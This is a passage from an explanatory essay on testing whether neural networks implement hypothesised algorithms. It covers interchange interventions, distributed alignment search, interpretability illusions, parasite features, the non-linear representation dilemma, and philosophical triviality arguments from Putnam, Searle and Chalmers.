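Here N(b ← s) is the network's answer on base b after a swap from source s, and A(b ← s) is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. The three-shape task has 81 inputs, so a full test of B1 takes 81² = 6,561 swaps. A full test that swaps B1 and B2 at once, each from its own source, takes 81³ = 531,441 joint swaps.

An IIA of 1 for every variable shows only that the tested interventions have the same effect at both levels, although *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes it to cover all possible interventions. A lower score needs to be compared with the score of a pattern that has no effect. With such a pattern, the network would still agree with the algorithm whenever B1 had the same value on the base and the source. In the three-shape task, that is 5/9 of the pairs, so the pattern would score 56%. It would score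 0 if we tested only pairs on which B1 differs.

### Why single nodes can fail

Early tests of this kind required researchers to guess which nodes carried each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who guess wrong may miss real structure. The tests also assumed that each variable had its own nodes.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a network that computes AND. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it answers "true" if O is positive:

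H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs as separate variables and then checks that both are 1. Suppose we match the first variable to H₁, run the network on the base input (0, 1), and replace H₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1). The same swap in the algorithm makes both variables 1, so the algorithm should output "true". In the network, H₁ changes to 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94, so O is −0.26 and the answer is "false".

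The algorithm fails this test only because we looked at single nodes. The weights turn the input through 20 degrees, and we can turn it back:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

Y₁ now equals x₁ and Y₂ equals x₂. If we swap Y₁ and convert back to H₁ and H₂, the network reaches the state it has on (1, 1). O is then 0.08, and the answer is "true".

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this one. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. They start with an arbitrary rotation R. For many pairs of inputs, they rotate the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's.

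If the variable has only one coordinate, the method amounts to finding a direction v of length 1. The swap changes the base activations h_b to

h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · v) v,

which gives them the source's strength along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

*Finding Alignments* applied DAS to a network with three hidden layers that had learned hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector, and the network answered perfectly even on objects it had not met in training. The table gives the best IIA for the first hidden layer:

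| High-level description | DAS | Single nodes closest to the DAS result | Brute-force search over nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares both pairs | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Compares only the first pair before the last step | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Carries the first object forward | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The brute-force search tried only blocks of neighbouring nodes, so it could do worse than the nodes closest to the DAS result. The first two descriptions can both be true, since the second only leaves out B2. The test gives no support to the third, although it solves the task equally well. Scores for comparing both pairs reached at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, compared with about 0.50 for chance. This may be because those layers had begun to combine the comparisons into an answer.

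A pattern could look like B1 if it stored the first two objects and later layers compared them. To check, the researchers held the first rotation fixed and looked for the first object's identity inside the pattern for B1. The best IIA was 0.51, so the pattern seems to hold the result of the comparison and not the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, and the algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal") and another for negation. IIA was 1.00 in layer 9. But the entailment pattern split almost perfectly into representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98 for the first. The label "the first word entails the second" predicts the effect of swapping the whole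 pattern, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that BERT has already computed the relation at that point.

These scores are for the pairs used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three runs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores DAS on swaps held out from training, which is a better test because a rotation has many parameters and can overfit the training pairs. With the original DAS, researchers also have to try different numbers of coordinates by hand, but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number along with the rotation.

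### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test whether a swap changes the output as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead tests whether the network's behaviour stays the same after replacing the pattern with one from another input that has the same label. If the label meets the same-label condition, no such replacement should change the behaviour.

The labels for B1 pass this test in the hand-built equality network when its inputs are 0 or 1. If we had instead labelled H₁ and H₂ "the first object", we could have replaced their values on (1, 0, 1, 0) with their values on (1, 1, 0, 0), which would have changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Over all inputs, random replacements under this wrong label would change half the answers.

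Redwood Research used the method on induction, which is how a small language model handles repeated text, and on a network that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation can score well without being detailed. For example, "The network computes the answer somehow" is hard to refute because it permits very few replacements.

### An interpretability illusion

DAS searches for a direction that gives the right answers when swapped. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS may find one that the network doesn't normally use.

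The simplest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that returns its input. For an input x, the hidden nodes hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. They call the first node disconnected because it has no connection to the output, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. The third node carries x to the output.

Suppose we now swap the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1. The hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third node would also have given 5. The swap uses the difference between the inputs at the first node to change the second node, though nothing passes between these nodes in an ordinary run.

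Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct name is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found evidence that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. They found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

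They trained one DAS direction on the nodes of that MLP and another on the residual stream just after it. The MLP has 3,072 nodes but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers either name, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

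| What they swapped | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part that later components read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations there | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The learned MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that no later component reads was removed. Swapping all the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual stream direction worked on all three measures, although the part of it that later components read is only an estimate based on three of the later heads. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for variables in the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at the last token passes through it, and then testing which components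 write to and read from those variables.

They also used DAS to make a larger model, GPT2-XL, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared without the unread part. They showed that such swaps are closely related to a method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This may explain why others found that an edit could succeed in a layer that didn't seem to store the fact.

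### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing the unread part can make a good direction fail too. In the small network, the third node's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If we swap from 5 into 1 along the second part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

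That calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. The illusory direction does better under the same treatment, giving 2.6. If we stretch the remaining part to length 1, both directions give 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Stretching therefore removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. With or without stretching, the test does not single out the illusory direction.

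They also argue more generally that inputs can move activations in directions that later layers ignore, so a true pattern may well include a part that those layers don't read. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that, after a rotation of their small network, the illusory direction can appear to be the one that carries x. They had also accepted that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, but considered this unlikely because, by their argument, an illusory direction should exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

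Wu and colleagues also question the evidence, because they regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They compare it with an IIA of about 85% for the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used in training. They add that the measure "preference removed" can be misleading. If a swap lowered the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it would remove about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three shifts of about half the preference could together change the answer.

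In the Eiffel Tower experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say this matches the network to an uninteresting algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that we should expect many directions to produce this match.

When they ran DAS on GPT-2 themselves, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, in line with the earlier results. The output of layer 8's attention reached 48%, but no single head scored above 0%, and the two heads that mattered most scored less than 20% together. The signal seems to be spread over many heads, so testing one head at a time would have missed it.

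The MLP results are a good reason not to infer a variable from a partial effect on the output. But they don't show that a wrong description can have a high IIA on new inputs, because the direction in the name task changed few answers and the directions for facts were tested only on the pairs used to train them.

### Parasite features

A wrong description might pass an intervention test. Researchers already knew that an unrestricted non-linear alignment map can match any network to any algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches.

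They imagine a language model that uses singular and plural verbs correctly. We add a node that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but give it no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. Its value is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". Another direction, number, controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Both subjects are singular, so its value is −1 for both. The states, written as (gender, number), are (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman".

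Next, we swap along the 45-degree line, v = (1, 1)/√2, from a "woman" input into a "man" input. The states differ by (4, 0), whose strength along v is 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2). The new state is (0, 1), and the model outputs "the man are".

The false rule "use a plural verb if the subject is a woman" predicts this result:

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Model's verb | Rule's prediction |
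|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | (−2, −1) | is | is |
| man | woman | (0, 1) | are | are |
| woman | man | (0, −3) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (2, −1) | is | are |

Testing only pairs with different subjects would give an IIA of 100% and miss the model's failure to follow the rule in ordinary use. The last row shows this failure because swapping a value for itself changes nothing.

Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the alignment map joins them although the model does not. They consider Makelov's illusion a special case. In general, the separating direction may have a real use elsewhere in the model, and the steering direction need not be dormant; in our example, the number direction always controls verbs.

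They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a match under three conditions:

1. There is a steering direction. The output is of one kind when the reading along it is above a threshold S, and of the other kind when it is below −S.
2. There is a separating direction. Its reading is above a threshold D for every input with the property, and below −D for every input without it.
3. The directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (M + S)/2D.

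M is the largest size of any ordinary steering reading. The gap is the smallest distance between S and the size of an ordinary steering reading. The spread is the largest difference in the separating reading between two inputs of the same kind.

We can see roughly where the inequality comes from if we suppose that a swap moves the steering reading by k times the difference in the separating reading. Inputs of different kinds differ by at least 2D in the separating reading, and a swap between them may have to move the steering reading by M + S to cross to the other side, so we need 2Dk > M + S. Inputs of the same kind can differ by as much as the spread, and a swap between them must not change the output, so we also need k × spread < gap. Some value of k meets both requirements exactly when the inequality holds.

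For example, let S be 0.5 and keep the number reading at −1, so M is 1 and the gap is 0.5. If the gender readings range from 1.8 to 2.2 in size, the spread is 0.4 and D can be 1.7. The left side is 1.25 and the right side is about 0.44, so a k such as 0.5 works.

Our 45-degree swap has k = 0.5, the most that any single direction can give when the two original directions are at right angles. A general linear map can stretch the activations and make k larger. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions.

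The algorithm can match the network on every pair only if the network also gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. This requirement excludes the absurd rule about women and plural verbs, but it doesn't help when the network performs the task well.

### Carrying the one

Addition is such a task. The usual method adds the ones digits and the tens digits, and carries 1 to the tens if the ones add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had treated "carry the one" as a plausible variable in the model. But DAS had failed to find this variable with a rotation.

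Sutter and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible alignment map. It rotates the residual stream at the last token, then applies any invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The test swaps only the first of these two coordinates. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Without the carry, the tens digit should fall by one, changing the answer from 91 to 81.

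On sums held back from training, the new map changed the tens digit in this way much more reliably than a rotation did. This could have meant that Llama stores the carry in a form that rotations can't isolate, so Sutter and colleagues examined the two coordinates in layer 20, where the swaps worked best.

### Checks on a passing result

They first moved the activations for randomly chosen sums to points all over the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how each move changed the answer. Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters were in a region where the model gave its usual answer. Beyond this region, the answer went up by 10 on one side and down by 10 on the other.

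A sweep of our gender example would look similar, with "man" and "woman" at different points on the side where the model writes "is". Sutter and colleagues swept a subspace for real subject-verb agreement in another model, Pythia 1B, and found singular subjects in the region for singular verbs and plural subjects in the region for plural verbs.

The second check compares the separating and steering directions. In the subspace for real agreement, they could lie along the same line. In the carry subspace, they were at right angles, which suggests that the map had joined two unrelated directions. The angle isn't enough on its own, because an invertible linear map can change it. The positions of the clusters are better evidence, because such a map can't move a cluster from one output region to another.

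Sutter and colleagues also changed answers by amounts other than 10 using the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one. A real carry variable would explain a change of 10, but not these other changes.

Next, they ablated the subspace by removing its contribution to the activations and letting the model continue. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so Llama barely needed the feature for addition, even though swapping it controlled the tens digit. They acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable, because Llama might represent one elsewhere or non-linearly.

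This check is unnecessary for a rule that the model does not follow. Removing the gender node would not affect the model's choice of verb, but we don't need that result to reject the rule about women and plural verbs, because the rule had already failed on ordinary sentences.

Random controls help interpret a small drop in accuracy. When Sutter and colleagues removed ten random two-dimensional subspaces from the same layer, accuracy averaged 99.12% (± 0.13 points). Removing the learned subspace gave 98.8%, slightly below this range. The subspace may therefore play some slight role in addition, but the drop is far too small for the network to depend on it for the carry in every sum that needs one.

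Researchers can also randomise the network. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the MLP in GPT-2 with random ones and still found a direction that affected the choice of name, even more strongly than the original direction did. The learned weights therefore can't have been what made the illusory direction work.

*Finding Alignments* ran DAS on entirely random networks that performed the equality task at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance. IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input, because DAS had more accidental structure to search. A random control should therefore be as large as the network under test, and DAS should be given the same number of coordinates in both.

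## Rule out mappings that would fit any network

The false match for "carry the one" required an alignment map that could stretch activations as well as rotate them. A researcher with enough freedom in choosing the map could match a network to any algorithm for its task, and the match would be no evidence of how the network works. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem long before anyone ran an interchange intervention.

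### A stone that follows a traffic light's rules

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite-state automaton, a simple computing device that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. A traffic light is one example. It goes from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. Now suppose that a stone is warming in the sun by one degree a minute:

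| Minute | Temperature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11° | green |
| 2 | 12° | amber |
| 3 | 13° | red |
| 4 | 14° | green |
| 5 | 15° | amber |
| 6 | 16° | red |

We have defined "green" as 11 or 14 degrees, "amber" as 12 or 15, and "red" as 13 or 16. With these labels, the stone's temperature sequence matches the traffic light's rules for all six minutes. The labels even satisfy the same-label condition, since 11 and 14 degrees are both "green" and lead to 12 and 15 degrees, which are both "amber".

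The method works for any automaton as long as the object never returns to an earlier state. If the stone had gone back to 11 degrees in the third minute, that temperature would have needed two labels, "green" and "red". Putnam avoided this problem by using an object's total physical state, which he argued never repeats exactly because outside influences keep changing it.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1992. He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes a recent example from Lerchner, in which the same sequence of voltages could be Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or a list of stock prices, depending on how we label it.

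Putnam's argument about the stone needs a change for systems with inputs and outputs. He argued that such a system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If he is right, the two lamp networks would implement each other's algorithms, and there would be no fact about which steps either one used.

### Chalmers's reply

The labels on the stone describe only what happened, while a traffic light's rules also cover what would have happened under other conditions. For example, if an engineer had switched the light to red in the second minute, it would have turned green in the third. David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a system carries out a computation only if it would make the right transition from every state, including states it never enters.

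Chalmers also saw that this requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose we attach a dial with three positions to the stone. Position 1 uses the labels in the table. Position 2 moves every label on by one colour, so that 11 degrees is "amber" and 12 is "red". Position 3 moves them on by two. If we turn the dial from 1 to 2 in the second minute, the stone switches from "amber" to "red", and a minute later it is "green", as the rules require.

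He therefore described computations as combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of values. Each value must have its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. For example, the traffic-light controller at a crossroads has one value for each road's light. A stone with a dial doesn't implement that controller because it has no separate part for each road.

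Constructive abstraction makes much the same demands, and the hand-built equality network meets them when its inputs are 0 or 1.

### How the problem returned

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own nodes, so researchers first recode the activations with an alignment map and then look for separate coordinates in the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation this way and call it abstraction-under-translation. But each new coordinate can depend on every node in a layer. The value of requiring separate parts therefore depends on which recodings we allow.

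In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow every invertible recoding, we gain almost nothing. For any algorithm and any network that together meet five conditions, there is an alignment map under which the network agrees with the algorithm on every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that we could put them in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images both qualify.
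2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is at least one activation vector that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own node, in the right order, with at least one node to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meets the second. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but they cite work suggesting this is rare in practice.

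The three-shape equality task illustrates the proof. We first number the 81 inputs. If the recoded layer has one coordinate for B1, one for B2 and one spare, we recode the activations for input 7 as (7, 7, 7), those for input 12 as (12, 12, 12), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the label maps can compute B1 from the first coordinate and B2 from the second.

If we swap B1 from input 12 into input 7, we get (12, 7, 7). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation vector it stands for. We can work out the algorithm's prediction from B1 for input 12 and B2 for input 7. If the prediction is "yes", we pick an unused activation vector that makes the network answer "yes". The third condition guarantees that at least one vector does this, and all vectors close enough to it give the same answer, so we will not run out of unused ones.

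There are 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Ordinary runs produce 81 of them, and we choose an activation vector for each of the other 531,360. The full proof repeats this process layer by layer. It works for infinite lists of inputs because a single real number can identify any item on such a list.

Here, whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answer in advance and then chooses activations that make the network output that answer, so the network itself does nothing to combine B1 with B2.

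Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof does not apply exactly to real language models. A 32-bit coordinate has about 4.3 billion possible values, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token texts, so one coordinate cannot identify them all. Limited precision still offers little protection in practice, because a test set is much smaller than the set of all possible texts.

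### What learned maps can do

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples can find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. To see what training can find, they ran distributed alignment search with a reversible network, or RevNet, in place of a rotation. Each step of a RevNet adds to one half of the vector an amount calculated from the other half, so subtracting the same amount always undoes the step, however complicated the calculation. They scored the maps on examples held back from training.

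They first used a trained network with three hidden layers of 16 nodes that solved the equality task. With linear maps, the IIA for comparing both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop had seemed to show where in the network the comparisons took place, but it disappeared with the more powerful map.

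In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, compared with about 50% by chance.

The algorithm that carries the first object forward stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Additional experiments suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity but that the RevNet was too small to use it. RevNets matched the trained network almost perfectly to the two algorithms that compare pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard's statement that the necessary interventions were too complex for even RevNets to learn is therefore true only of the algorithm that carries the first object forward.

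Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task in which John gives Mary a drink and the model has to supply her name. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the first or second person named is giving the drink. The algorithm then outputs the other name. An eight-layer RevNet matched this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly weighted models of every size. It also matched the algorithm to the trained models, though less well for the two smallest, which had never learned the task.

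Networks that fail the task can also score well, even though the theorem assumes a network that solves it. In the construction above, the fifth condition matters only when a swap changes nothing. Every swap between two different inputs creates a new combination, and the map can assign it any answer. Of the 6,561 pairs in a full test of B1, only 81 match an input with itself. A network that got every ordinary input wrong could still have an IIA of 80/81, or 98.8%. Researchers should therefore report a network's ordinary accuracy alongside its IIA.

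The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect scores before, during and after this point. RevNets with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training had finished. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the eight-layer RevNet on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low.

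### A circuit that already has the answer

Very simple systems can raise the same problem. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's second circuit for the equality task, D1 compares the first pair and D2 computes the whole answer, which C copies. We can recode these two nodes by setting B1 = D1, and letting B2 be 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise:

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
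| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single node holds B2, which is 1 only when D1 and D2 are equal. The recoding still passes intervention tests. Suppose both pairs match, and we want to set B1 to 0 while keeping B2 at 1. D1 and D2 must stay equal, so we set both to 0. C then changes from 1 to 0, as it should under the algorithm. Every other swap of B1 or B2 also works.

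We can argue that this circuit carries out the equality algorithm because the algorithm correctly predicts what will happen whenever we change B1, B2 or both. We can also change either variable without disturbing the other, in any order. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that an operation on the circuit, and not simply a set of states, represents "the first pair matches".

The case against the description is that D1 has no effect on the answer, so C changed only because we changed D2. D2 already held the answer, and the recoding had to rewrite it to keep B2 fixed. The recoding therefore combined B1 with B2 and the circuit did not, so the description is not faithful.

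The circuit might still follow the algorithm at a finer level. D2 has to compute the answer somehow, and it might do so by making two comparisons or by counting the 1s. The recoding gives us no evidence about which method it uses.

### Linear maps only

A ban on non-linear maps would exclude this recoding. Suppose that a linear map gives B1 one of two coordinates. Swapping that coordinate changes D2 by an amount that depends only on how far apart the source and base readings are. Now consider two swaps:

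| Base (D1, D2) | Source (D1, D2) | What the swap must do to D2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | raise it from 0 to 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | lower it from 1 to 0 |

In both cases, the source has the same D2 as the base and a D1 lower by 1. The swap must therefore change D2 by the same amount each time, so it cannot raise D2 in one case and lower it in the other.

Linear maps also have the advantage of isolating variables that later layers can easily read. In the Pythia experiment, scores for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They also point out that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even these maps may have learned some of the task. Parasite features are another reason not to treat linearity as a guarantee.

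A ban on non-linear maps could also exclude true descriptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector in these networks indicates the symbol, and its order of magnitude indicates the position. For example, an "a" in first place might add 1 along the direction for "a", while an "a" in second place adds 0.1, so the sequence "aa" gives 1.1. Both positions use the same line, so no linear map can give each its own coordinate. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, so for now the ban may exclude few true descriptions of such models.

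### Complexity penalties and random controls

Researchers could instead allow every map and penalise the complicated ones. The map in the proof would be penalised heavily, because for the equality task it needs 531,360 separate choices to reproduce a rule with four cases. Most comparisons are less clear. A rotation of a 16-node layer has 120 adjustable parameters, while a RevNet can have as many as the researcher likes. If the rotation scores 90% and the RevNet scores 100%, we need to know how much extra complexity a ten-point gain justifies.

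Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide whether to require linear maps, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who require them may miss real variables, but without that requirement they may find variables everywhere. The same argument arose over probes, and neither of two approaches settled it. Some researchers measured how accuracy grew with a probe's complexity. Others added the length of a probe's description to the length of the information needed to correct its errors.

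The random-network control is a simpler check. The eight-layer RevNet fails this check on Pythia, so its scores on Pythia are not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

The comparison can also mislead. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had concentrated the models' activations in a few directions, which made information harder for the map to access. If so, a low score relative to the control would reflect both the shape of the activations and the algorithm. Passing the check also doesn't prove that a description is right. The recoding of D1 and D2 would probably fail on a circuit with random rules, but it still wouldn't be a faithful description of the original circuit.

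### Natural groupings and independent meanings

The stone's labels look wrong partly because "green" covers 11 and 14 degrees but not the temperatures in between. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith for the idea that only natural groupings of physical states should count. This is a promising way to exclude artificial mappings, but we have to decide what makes a grouping natural.

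A label can be good even when the states that share it are not close together. In the hand-built equality network, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) share the label "the first pair differs", but both are closer to (0, 0), which means that the pair matches, than to each other. The label is still good because the next layer treats the two states alike. A better test of naturalness than closeness is whether later parts of the network respond to the distinction the label draws. The recoded circuit fails this test because no part of it responds to whether D1 and D2 are equal.

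Philosophers such as Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla suggest another limit on mappings. If we had an account of what a system's states mean, we could reject any mapping that gave them the wrong meanings. The account would have to be independent of the algorithm, or we would be justifying the algorithm with meanings that depend on it for their own justification.

Harding's first two conditions for representation (information and use) do not provide this independence. In the proof, every coordinate identifies the whole input, so each one carries information about every property we might name. The recoded circuit also appears to meet the condition on use, because removing the information about the second pair without changing D1 requires scrambling D2, which makes the answers worse. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore suggest that the circuit meets both conditions.

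An account based on learned function gives a different result, because D1 contributes nothing to the answer, so training could not have preserved it for helping the circuit answer correctly. But this account depends on the circuit's history, so it would not apply to the same circuit if someone had wired it by hand with no purpose in mind for D1.

### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai, who write about whether computation could give rise to consciousness, argue that triviality arguments run together three kinds of choice.

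The choice of labels is arbitrary, because calling a voltage "0" or "1" doesn't change what the device would do under any intervention.

Choosing a partition includes deciding where the system's boundary lies, which variables it has, and which interventions to consider. Theory guides these decisions, but they can be wrong, because interventions may not have the effects the partition leads us to expect.

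The grain is how finely we distinguish the system's states. Ma and Kanai argue that once we have fixed a partition, the system's own dynamics can determine the grain. They mention effective information, which measures how much we learn about the next state when someone sets the current state at random. If we set the stone to one of its six temperatures at random, we learn which of the six comes next, which is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If we set it to one of its three colours at random, we learn log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so by this measure the temperatures are the better grain.

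This measure doesn't always favour the finer description. In the three-shape equality task, the answer is "yes" for 5/9 of the inputs, so setting the shapes at random gives 0.99 bits of information about the answer. Setting B1 and B2 at random gives exactly 1 bit. This tiny difference favours the labelled variables, but it would be the same whatever we named them.

According to Ma and Kanai, Putnam's and Searle's arguments defeat any view that makes computation a matter of labels, but do not apply to grain. This is a good reply to the claim that computation depends only on the observer. It is a weaker reply to the theorem, because an alignment map is a choice of partition. Ma and Kanai accept that their account has no principle within the system for choosing a partition, and that the choice of grain depends on the partition. They expect interventions to expose bad partitions, but the maps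 in the theorem pass every interchange intervention.

Researchers might expose mappings that would fit any network by testing whether labels and predictions still hold after small changes to the activations, as well as after swaps. The map in the proof only has to work for a countable set of activation vectors. If we change one node very slightly, the network will usually give the same answer, but the new state will almost certainly lie outside that set, where the map need not give sensible labels. Under a rotation, by contrast, a slight change in the activations changes the coordinates only slightly.

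### A permissive definition of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the theorem's conclusion. On their minimal definition, a network implements an algorithm if any map at all translates one into the other, so the recoded circuit implements the equality algorithm. They reason that if explaining a system means knowing how to control it and what would have happened under different conditions, the map provides both.

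They compare the theorem to results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People often welcome such results because they let us infer something about a system's internal structure from its success. These results also place no limits on how we map the structure to the system.

But Geiger, Harding and Icard think a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation. If we wanted to explain only how one fixed system behaves on a fixed list of inputs, they think we could hardly ask for more than a successful translation. Usually we also want to know how a network will handle new inputs or respond to further training, and a translation that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

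This position is consistent, but if every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, then to say that a network implements the equality algorithm is to say hardly more than that it gets the answers right. The promised control is also weaker than it sounds, because whoever builds the map in the proof has to know what the algorithm would answer after each swap.

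A researcher can make the claim informative again by specifying the allowed maps. The trained equality network matches the algorithm under a rotation of its first hidden layer, but the circuit with D1 and D2 matches it only under a recoding that itself computes the answer.

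## Choose between descriptions that pass the same tests

Restricting the allowed maps does not guarantee that only one description will pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. To test whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, the paper reports experiments on trained networks small enough for a computer to list most of the candidates.

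### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The first example is a network that computes XOR, the rule that lights the lamp when the two switches differ. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes each, and one output. The maps were much stricter than rotations. Each high-level variable was either 0 or 1, and its value depended only on the range in which the activations of particular nodes fell.

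The researchers searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they isolated each part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, ran it alone, and kept the parts that still computed XOR. They then looked for ways to label every node in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a formula for XOR and looked for nodes that matched its intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

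The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas. Both had perfect matches, 159 in total.

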